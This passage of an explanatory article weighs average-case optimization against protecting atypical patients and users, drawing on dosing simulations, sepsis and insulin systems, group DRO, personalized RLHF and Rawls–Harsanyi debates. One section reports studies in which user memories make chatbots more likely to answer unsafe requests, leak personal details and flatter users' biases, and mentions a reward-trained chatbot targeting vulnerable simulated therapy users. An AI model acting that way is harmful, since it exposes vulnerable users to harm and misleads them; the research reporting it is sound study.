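It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to each patient. Xie and colleagues also tried a definition under which progression counts only if the tumor grows during treatment. AT50 then reached 52.6 months, while the learned policy and a rule that withheld the drug whenever the protocol allowed both reached 53.8. Most of AT50's disadvantage therefore comes from tumors that grow too large during breaks, and a fixed rule that restarted the drug earlier might avoid much of that. The researchers have good reason to count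 growth during breaks, since it exposes patients to a tumor that would count as progression under treatment. But they compared their policy with AT50's original thresholds, not with the best fixed thresholds for their simulator. Comparing it with those thresholds, or with the same network without its memory, would show how much the history contributes.

### Errors in the blood test

A policy that infers a patient's context from measurements can get it wrong if the measurements are inaccurate. Xie and colleagues added random errors of up to about 20% to each PSA reading, close to the smallest change doctors can distinguish from normal variation. The learned policy's mean fell from 50.4 to 33.0 months, and its harm rate rose from 0.2% to 14.4%. AT50's mean fell to 16.5 months, barely better than continuous treatment, and its harm rate was 43.8%.

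Training with the same errors restored most of the benefit. The resulting policy reached 44.5 months and harmed 2.0% of patients. When PSA was exact, it reached only 45.9 months, about four and a half months less than the policy trained without errors.

These errors were independent from month to month, so they are the easiest kind for a policy with memory to average out. An error that persists in one patient would be harder to handle. For example, the simulator assumes that sensitive and resistant cells produce equal amounts of PSA. If a man's resistant cells produced less, his reading would be misleading every month.

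### Patients who don't follow the model

The policy's inferences also depend on the simulator's account of how tumors behave. In the original model, every patient has the same growth rates and the same strength of competition between cells. To prepare for other possibilities, Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of multipliers for these quantities and applied one pair each month. With probability 1 − *ρ* the pair was random. With probability *ρ*, a second network, the adversary, chose it. They trained the adversary to shorten the time before progression and the policy to lengthen it:

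$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\left[J(\pi,\sigma;c)\right]$$

Here *σ* is the adversary's policy. The objective still averages over patients, because the adversary can change how tumors behave but not which patients are treated.

The table shows mean months before progression, with harm rates in parentheses where the researchers report them. The last column is for a policy trained with *ρ* = 0.25.

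| Test condition | AT50 | Ordinary training | Trained with PSA errors | Trained against adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, exact PSA | 29.6 (28.4%) | 50.4 (0.2%) | 45.9 (0.1%) | 48.8 (0.0%) |
| PSA errors | 16.5 (43.8%) | 33.0 (14.4%) | 44.5 (2.0%) | 38.7 |
| Random changes in dynamics | 19.0 (44.4%) | 45.7 (8.9%) | 47.2 | 53.3 (1.0%) |
| Adversary chooses in a quarter of months | 17.9 (45.9%) | 39.1 (12.2%) | 40.9 | 46.6 (1.3%) |
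| Adversary chooses every month | 11.7 (65.1%) | 17.5 (29.1%) | 18.8 | 23.3 (0.6%) |

Training against the adversary greatly reduced harm, with only a small loss in the original model. The policies lost 1.6 to 2.2 months in that model, depending on the value of *ρ* used in training. They harmed at most 1.7% of virtual patients under any change in dynamics tested, including changes drawn separately from those used in training.

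The 1.7% figure does not apply to the 32 patients fitted to clinical records. For these, Xie and colleagues used policies trained on a broader virtual population. When the adversary chose every month, those policies harmed between 8.4% and 16.7% of the 32, compared with 47.3% for the ordinary learned policy and 79.3% for AT50. With the separately drawn changes, the broadly trained policies harmed none. The adversary is deliberately extreme, but the result shows that a low harm rate in one simulated population may not hold in another.

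All these figures come from simulation, and no patient has been treated using these policies. The 32 men were also a selected group. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, explain that the trial enrolled only men whose PSA had already fallen by at least half on abiraterone. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* reports that the comparison patients met the same criteria. The data behind the simulator therefore exclude men who respond poorly to the drug. The shared growth and competition values also fit three of the 32 men less well than the others, and these may be the atypical patients whom a learned policy would serve worst.

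### Sorting people into groups

When a system has little history for each person, developers can instead assign people to groups and use a policy made for each group. Suppose a test detects 80% of the atypical patients in the dose example and never flags a typical one. The clinic gives 4 units to flagged patients and 10 to everyone else. Only the missed patients, who are 2% of the population, now have any loss, so the average loss falls from 3.24 to 0.72. But each missed patient now has a loss of 36 instead of 29.16. The clinic could account for missed patients by giving everyone unflagged 9.87 units, but this would lower the missed patients' loss only to 34.5.

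Repeating the test would help if its errors were random. If the same patients lacked the marker every time, only their response to treatment could reveal the mistake.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how much grouping patients might help in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They fitted a separate simulator to each of 770 intensive-care patients and held out 70 of them for testing. They then trained policies on the whole population, on clusters of patients with similar dynamics, and on each individual. The table shows SOFA scores, which measure organ failure, so lower is better.

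| Policy trained on | Mean score during treatment | Final score | Patients with a lower final score than under the population policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.96 | 7.34 | – |
| Cluster | 7.23 | 6.61 | 71.4% |
| Individual | 6.41 | 5.63 | 91.4% |

The cluster policies achieved a little under half the improvement that individual policies did. They did no better than the population policy for 20 of the 70 patients, or for 24 when the policy could also choose how long to wait between decisions. The advantage was less reliable for policies trained on a fixed set of records. One such method's cluster policies beat its population policy for only four of ten patients.

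A hospital could not simply copy these results. The individual policy is an ideal reference, trained on a simulator fitted to the patient's whole record, including the part a doctor would not have seen yet. The clusters also depend on these simulators, even for the held-out patients. A doctor with a new patient would have to guess the right cluster from a few measurements and would sometimes get it wrong. Wang and colleagues leave open how to infer a patient's traits from a short history.

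### Grouping users by what they prefer

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they group users by taste. Gopinadh and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance in their simulation, where separate reward models greatly improved accuracy. Results with real raters have been weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups. A pooled reward model predicted their choices correctly 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models. Guessing would be right half the time, so none of the models had learned much, and the experiment provides little evidence about grouping itself.

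The raters may also have been too similar for personalization to help much. In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each of five raters from the same dataset agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Personalization helped far more on a dataset whose users had directly opposed preferences.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) finds that estimating each user's preferences separately and then grouping similar users becomes unreliable when each user has given little feedback. Its method pools feedback within each group and keeps revising both the groups and their rewards, which gives more stable results.

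A model can also adapt to a user's past choices without explicit groups, but this doesn't guarantee that it will serve unusual users well. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on two datasets. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted users' choices.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
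| Standard training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Of the personalization methods VPL, GPO and P-RLHF, two predicted the minority's choices in Personal-LLM less accurately than standard training did. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that a model is applying the majority's tastes to people with opposite ones. Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which sums over all comparisons and so gives most weight to common preferences.

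The PAFO method first trains one model on everybody, then further trains copies of it on minority groups. A final model learns to reproduce the judgments of whichever copy suits each comparison. PAFO needs group labels during training but not when the final model is used. It improved on simple reweighting by less than two points for minorities, but avoided the drop in majority performance that reweighting caused in DSP.

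GPO's results show how averages can mislead here too. Dong and colleagues found that GPO was the best method for new users. With only 30 to 300 comparisons from each person, it came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on about 100,000. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a pooled model. But they judged that GPO did not protect minority users, which is consistent with its 34% result in Zhao and colleagues' test.

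Adding more users to the training data may not solve this. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that diversity is useful only when users' preferences differ in ways that can change the system's decision, which demographic variety doesn't ensure. In the dose example, records from patients of every age and background would not teach the clinic to treat atypical patients if everyone in the records needed about 10 units.

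### Decisions made before the system knows the person

In the daily dosing example, an atypical patient's first dose is still 9.4 units, because the controller has no history for that patient yet. If one overdose could do lasting harm, adjusting later doses would be too late to prevent it.

Commercial insulin systems start from simple assumptions. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, the iLet pump starts with an estimate of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight each day, then adapts to the person's glucose and insulin history. For a 70 kg adult, that is 42 units. If that adult needs only 21, the initial estimate is twice their true need, although the pump also responds to glucose readings.

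The Omnipod 5 uses disposable pumps that last about three days. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* explains that the system's developers restrict the algorithm while the user wears the first pump, and that adaptation generally settles after six to nine days. Like the shield described earlier, a limit on early actions reduces the danger to people who need less insulin than expected, but it can leave people who need more with high glucose for longer.

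The iLet provides evidence from real patients that adaptation can work. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 13-week randomized trial in which the iLet raised time in range by 11 percentage points compared with usual care, without changing time spent with low glucose. The trial compared whole systems, so it cannot separate the effects of adaptation and automation. The results are also averages, so they do not show whether some patients did worse.

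A system can adapt only the quantities its designers allow to vary. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* notes that the iLet assumes insulin in the blood peaks 65 minutes after a dose for everyone. Its calculations therefore use the wrong timing for a person who absorbs insulin much more slowly.

What a system has learned can also become wrong. If a user switches to insulin that is twice as concentrated, the volumes the iLet has learned would deliver twice as much insulin. Users must therefore erase its history first and enter half their body weight, so that it restarts from a suitable dose.

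### What a chatbot does with what it remembers

Adapting a language model to one person can damage abilities that everyone needs. When Dong and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user, scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% on datasets where users disagreed strongly, but changed little where users mostly agreed.

Personal memories can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same unsafe requests with and without memories of a user's harmless conversations. The memories raised the rate of harmful answers by between 15.8% (from 23.1% to 26.8%) and 243.7% (from 9.0% to 30.9%), depending on the model and memory system. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, so newer ones may behave differently.

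Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to models treating personal details as a sign that the request has an innocent purpose. They varied the memories by adding conversations about themes such as depression, illness and money trouble. With the combination of model and memory system they examined most closely, the increase occurred mainly when the memories matched the subject of the request. A record of a user's distress could therefore weaken protection on the subjects where that user most needs it. Making the model check for this mistake reduced the effect.

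Other failures involve privacy and flattery. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with long-term memories. The median failure rate was 53% in cases designed to reveal whether a model would bring personal information into an unrelated conversation, and 97% in cases where memories could lead a model to reinforce the user's biases. So a person with an unusual condition may have to choose between disclosing it, at the risk of it surfacing in an unrelated conversation, and accepting answers meant for a typical user. Knowing more about users also makes it easier for a chatbot trained on a faulty reward to target vulnerable ones, as happened in the experiment with simulated therapy users.

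*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) proposes keeping memories about different parts of a user's life in separate compartments and giving the model only the relevant one. This should reduce leaks, but the system has to decide which compartment is relevant. If it files a recent operation under health and treats a request for a workout plan as a question about hobbies, the model will not receive the fact that makes the usual plan dangerous.

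## Which approach works best, and what should it cost everyone else?

No ranking of the remedies holds for every system, because the remedies need different information and protect different people. For example, a clinic that never recorded which patients were atypical can't train a model to serve them as a group, and a controller that treats each patient only once can't use a patient's response to adjust later treatment.

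| Remedy | What it must know | Whom it protects | Whom it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive objective (CVaR over people) | Each person's expected outcome | The worst-served fraction α, whoever they are | Groups much smaller than α | A higher average loss, and more training data as α shrinks |
| Worst-group optimization | A group label for each training example | The listed group with the highest loss | Unlisted groups, and atypical members of listed ones | A higher average loss if the groups' needs conflict |
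| Subgroup audit with correction | Outcomes, and traits that could define a group | Groups that a simple rule can pick out | Very small groups, and people whom no recorded trait distinguishes | Data collection and reviewers' time |
| Limit on harm | A baseline, and an estimate or bound on how people would have fared under it | People whom a new policy would make worse off | People whom the baseline already serves badly | Improvements that the limit blocks |
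| Adaptation | A history of each person's responses | People whose responses reveal how they differ | New users, and types missing from training | Poor early decisions, and some loss of privacy |

### The price in the dose example

The first two remedies change how much each patient counts, so the dose example can put a price on them. Lowering the common dose helps atypical patients and hurts typical ones. At dose *d*, sparing atypical patients one more unit of loss costs typical patients, in total,

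$$\frac{0.9\,(10-d)}{0.1\,(d-4)}$$

units. The last column gives this price at the dose each objective chooses.

| Objective | Dose | Loss per typical patient | Loss per atypical patient | Average loss | Price of sparing one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4 | 0.36 | 29.16 | 3.24 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 8.8 | 1.44 | 23.04 | 3.60 | 2.25 |
| Worst group | 7.0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9 |

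At a dose of 9.4 units, a slight reduction would cause typical patients to lose exactly as much in total as atypical patients gain, so the average can't fall any further. Optimizing for the worst group lowers the dose further, to the point where a slight reduction causes typical patients to lose 9 times as much in total as atypical patients gain.

The two remedies differ more when atypical patients are rarer. If they made up 1% of the population, the worst-group dose would still be 7, and the average loss would be 25 times its minimum. At that dose, the last unit of total loss removed from atypical patients would add 99 units to everyone else's. With CVaR at 0.5, it would add only about 2, but each atypical patient would still lose 34.6, compared with 35.3 under the mean. Because CVaR limits the loss added to everyone else, it gives rare groups little protection.

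These tradeoffs arise only because both types must get the same dose. If a system can treat people differently, ordinary training may already serve each group about as well as possible.

### When plain training wins

An early large study found just that. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. They covered five prediction tasks in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, and grouped patients by age, sex or race. They compared ordinary training on everyone with training a separate model for each group, sampling the groups equally, choosing the model version that did best on its worst-performing group, and five variants of group DRO.

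With few exceptions, no approach beat ordinary training for the whole population, the worst group or any other group. In one exception, equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in one task, but the study made so many comparisons that chance alone would produce some successes. The simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO.

One likely reason is that improving predictions for one group did little to worsen them for another. In the largest database, the models received each patient's age, sex and race, so they could make different predictions for different groups. The data also had no obvious shortcut for the models to unlearn, unlike the bird photographs on which group DRO had done well.

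Another reason is that group DRO compares raw losses. In the largest database, 0.7% of patients under 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 or over. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would give an average log loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. The older group therefore looks badly served mostly because its outcomes are harder to predict. When Pfohl and colleagues grouped patients by age, group DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The variant that subtracted the loss due to each group's death rate did the least damage. But the use of raw losses can't be the whole explanation, because a variant that instead compared how well the model ranked patients by risk did the most damage.

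The researchers caution that they mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, and that robust methods might help more with small datasets or very unequal groups. The demographic groups they used could also hide badly served patients.

Recent comparisons are mixed. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches and found no significant difference in how much accuracy varied between groups. Leaving the images uncorrected was among the best options for the worst-served group. Konti and colleagues found that robust training without group labels sometimes did worse than ordinary training for the worst-served group, because well-sampled majorities still dominated the robust training.

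Lower group losses don't guarantee better decisions either. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard robust training reduced the average group loss but also lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, by 2.1 points for broad labels and 1.4 for detailed ones. The paper's method, which updates the group weights differently, raised both scores by 1.1 points.

Group DRO did better in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which started with models that had learned a misleading shortcut. Most of the training sets had only 800 examples. Group DRO usually beat retraining the last layer, although it sometimes lowered accuracy for majority groups. Methods that first identify the misleading feature and then correct the model's use of it did even better.

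Group DRO seems most useful when ordinary training has learned a rule that fails a group and the same model could learn a better one. It can't supply information that the data lack, and when the groups' needs conflict, it can only move the loss from one group to another.

### Which data to add

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ordinary training may require more records from the group concerned, or new measurements that make its outcomes easier to predict. But more records don't always help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had been fine-tuned on any, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without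 any from that source.

The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. If the model represents patients with the same diagnosis similarly whichever group they belong to, it can learn the same rule from either group's records. The usual explanations did not predict the benefit, since some groups that were scarce in the original data or had poor results to begin with still gained nothing from a larger share. A developer can measure the difference in representations before paying for new data.

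Adding data from elsewhere can also do harm. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients in the "Other" racial category. Neither the number or share of a group's patients in the added data, nor their similarity to the hospital's own patients, predicted whether that group would benefit.

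Some of this volatility is probably noise. About 5% of that hospital's patients were in the "Other" category, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and each would count for nearly 5 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the added data carefully and then recalibrating the model's predictions. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy for the best and worst choices of added data.

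| Group | Best choice | Best choice, recalibrated | Worst choice | Worst choice, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The paper says that recalibration also improves the worst case on average, but in these figures it does so only for white patients. For the other two groups, it made the results of a bad choice of data worse. The results for the best choices are probably overstated, because the researchers identified those choices from results on the test patients.

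If no new data is available, developers can rebalance what they have. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), earlier research found that discarding majority examples can reduce a large network's errors on a minority even when giving minority examples more weight does not. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice between such methods dramatically affected accuracy on the worst group but barely changed the average. A developer who compared the methods by average accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the one that protected the minority.

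### Harsanyi, Rawls and the worst-off patient

When needs do conflict, someone has to decide what protection is worth. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would judge its institutions by how well the worst-off do, a standard he called the difference principle. He thought nobody would accept worse life prospects just so others could gain more in total.

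In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment, which he had used himself in the 1950s, but rejected the answer. He argued that a rational person in that position would maximize expected utility. For someone with an equal chance of being anyone, this means maximizing average utility. In the dose example, a patient who doesn't know his type has a 90% chance of being typical, so a dose of 9.4 gives him the lowest expected loss. He would choose 7 only if he ignored those odds and considered the worst case alone.

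Harsanyi thought that ignoring the odds leads to absurd choices. Anyone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in another city because the flight there might crash. He also described a doctor who has two patients with pneumonia but only enough antibiotic to treat one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favors the cancer patient, who is worse off, though the drug would do the otherwise healthy patient far more good.

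Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that a standard of fairness and a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. The job example is therefore not an objection to his principle, but the antibiotic example still is. Rawls answered such cases, as Harsanyi quotes him, by saying that the principle is not meant for small-scale decisions such as "how a doctor should treat his patients". Harsanyi replied that the same dilemma arises when a whole country allocates medical resources, and asked at what number of people the moral rules should change.

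The mean objective corresponds to Harsanyi's view and worst-group optimization to Rawls's, but neither match is exact. Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society and excluded decisions such as choosing a dose. An insulin controller used by millions of people is more like a standing rule than a single doctor's choice, but it is not a constitution or an economic system. Even within the law, philosophers disagree about how far Rawls's principle extends. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of property and contract law but not to all of the law on compensation for injuries. Rawls was also concerned with people's prospects over a whole life, while worst-group training helps the group with the highest loss on one task, which could be wealthy and otherwise healthy.

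Harsanyi's view has a different problem in practice, because he wanted to average people's utility and developers average whatever loss they have chosen. If an overdose is really five times as bad as an underdose of the same size, the best dose on average is 7.86, not 9.4. Minimizing average harm, measured correctly, would give atypical patients most of the protection that the worst-group objective gives them. Some apparent conflicts between the average and the tail may therefore come from a loss that mismeasures harm.

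The antibiotic case also resembles the case where group DRO gave all its weight to the noisier group, and comparing regret instead of loss helps here too. Without the drug, the healthy patient would lose decades and the cancer patient months, so minimizing the larger regret means giving the drug to the healthy patient.

### Counting the worst-off more, but not exclusively

Prioritarianism lies between the two views. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but it does not give the worst-off absolute priority. The matching objective penalizes large losses disproportionately, for example by averaging the square of each patient's loss. In the dose example, minimizing that average gives a dose of 8.05 units, with a loss of 3.8 for each typical patient and 16.4 for each atypical one. The average loss is 5.06.

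Prioritarianism also avoids the levelling-down objection, which applies to views that value equality for its own sake. If typical patients' results get worse and nobody else's improve, a prioritarian objective gets worse. But the worst-group objective doesn't change, as long as typical patients remain better off than atypical ones. Rawls proposed breaking such ties by comparing outcomes for the next worst-off person.

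Pfohl and colleagues warn that requiring equal accuracy can make predictions worse for every group, which does more damage than levelling down. A gap can also narrow because predictions improve for the worse-off group. In one comparison in *FairGen* (2026), adding synthetic medical images to the training data raised a model's accuracy score for male patients from 0.71 to 0.74, bringing it closer to the score for female patients without lowering theirs.

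Several families of objectives run from the mean to the minimum. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, study one that raises each group's average loss to a power:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} L_g(\theta)^{p/2}$$

At *p* = 2 this objective is the average over *m* groups, and as *p* grows it approaches the worst group's loss. Manoj and Patel count every group equally, which in the dose example would give 7 units at any *p*. If groups count in proportion to their size, the dose is 9.4 at *p* = 2, 8.05 at *p* = 4 and 7.36 at *p* = 10. With a thousand groups, any *p* above about 10 is nearly equivalent to worst-group optimization. Manoj and Patel suggest that objectives between the average and the worst group may also be easier to compute.

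Another family gives weight by rank. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalized Gini welfare function:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0$$

Here *u*₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off party and *u*₍*N*₎ that of the best-off. CVaR also weights by rank, but it gives no weight to anyone outside the worst fraction, whereas this objective gives everyone some weight. If the weights fall steadily to zero from the worst-off patient to the best-off, as in the ordinary Gini index of inequality, the worst-off tenth gets 19% of the total weight. The best dose is then 8.86, close to the result for CVaR at 0.5.

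Siddique and colleagues apply the function to a finished policy without retraining it. A second network estimates how each action would affect overall welfare, given what each party has received so far. The system then makes actions with high estimates more likely, so an operator can change the balance after deployment. But because the method multiplies the policy's existing probabilities, it can't introduce an action the policy never takes.

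*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared three ways of combining the rewards of groups with different opinions when training chatbots: the average, the minimum, and a weighted combination that gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. In the weighted combination, a group that has averaged 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one that has averaged 0.7, but every group keeps some weight. In tests with survey questions and small models, this method raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most settings, it also produced a higher overall score than using the minimum. The tests scored the models against another model's predictions of what each group would answer.

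### A floor for each person

A developer can also maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. It compares models by their effects on people rather than by their parameters.

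They describe each choice by a list of features and estimate how much each person values each one. A model's impact, *ψ*, is the average amount by which its choices change those features compared with choosing at random. If *θ*ₙ holds person *n*'s values, that person's welfare is the two lists multiplied together item by item and summed:

$$U_n = \theta_n^{\top}\psi$$

Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least to a close approximation. Maximizing average welfare while keeping everyone above a floor *b*ₙ is therefore a standard linear problem:

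$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \;\text{ for every } n$$

The solution is the same as giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. If the floor is as high as everyone can reach at once, the result is Rawls's minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each further rise in the floor lowers the average by at least as much as the one before.

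The dose example shows this increase. Guaranteeing that nobody loses more than 25 requires a dose of 9 and raises the average loss from 3.24 to 3.40. With a limit of 16, the average loss rises to 5.20, and with a limit of 9 it reaches 9.00. Because the first step adds little to the average loss, a developer who finds the average loss of the worst-group result too high can still give atypical patients some protection.

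The researchers tested floors using 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies. When they maximized average welfare, or simulated ordinary RLHF, some people did worse than if the chatbot had chosen at random. A floor at zero prevented this by design. It lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

They also prove that if training questions resemble those in use, pooled RLHF has the same average effects as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. Standard RLHF therefore maximizes neither Harsanyi's average nor Rawls's minimum.

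All this requires a good estimate of each person's preferences and a list of features that captures what people care about. The floor doesn't protect preferences that the features leave out. Someone must also choose where to set the floor, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave as a question of governance.

### Using the methods together

The remedies do different jobs, so developers can use several in sequence. *DuetMoE* (2026) combined two of them by giving each patient group its own part of the network and using robust training within each group. On eye scans and radiotherapy images, the combination performed better for the worst-served group than either method alone.

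Suppose the clinic runs an audit, finds that severe lows are concentrated among patients with a certain trait, and confirms this by following new patients. It then introduces the 90% accurate test described earlier and sets doses to minimize the average loss. Atypical patients' average loss falls to 11.6, about half its value under CVaR at 0.5, and the overall average falls too.

The clinic could go further and apply worst-group optimization to the two types. Flagged patients would get 4.6 units and the rest 9.4. Both types would then have the same average loss, 3.24.

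Yet one patient in ten would still lose 29.16 and the other nine would lose 0.36 each, as when everyone got 9.4 units. The patients with the larger loss would now be those the test misclassified. Nine in ten of them would be typical patients who received too little of the drug. That may be less dangerous than receiving too much, but these typical patients would all be worse off than before the clinic acted.

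Monitoring therefore has to follow individual patients as well as group averages. If the clinic treats patients daily, it can use the test result as a first guess and revise it after each dose. With the rough measurements from the earlier example, a typical patient whom the test flagged would start with a 50% probability of being atypical, and five measurements of 10 would bring that below 10%. For an atypical patient whom the test missed, it would take nine measurements of 4 to raise that probability to 50%. Until then, the patient's main protection would be a limit on the controller's initial doses.
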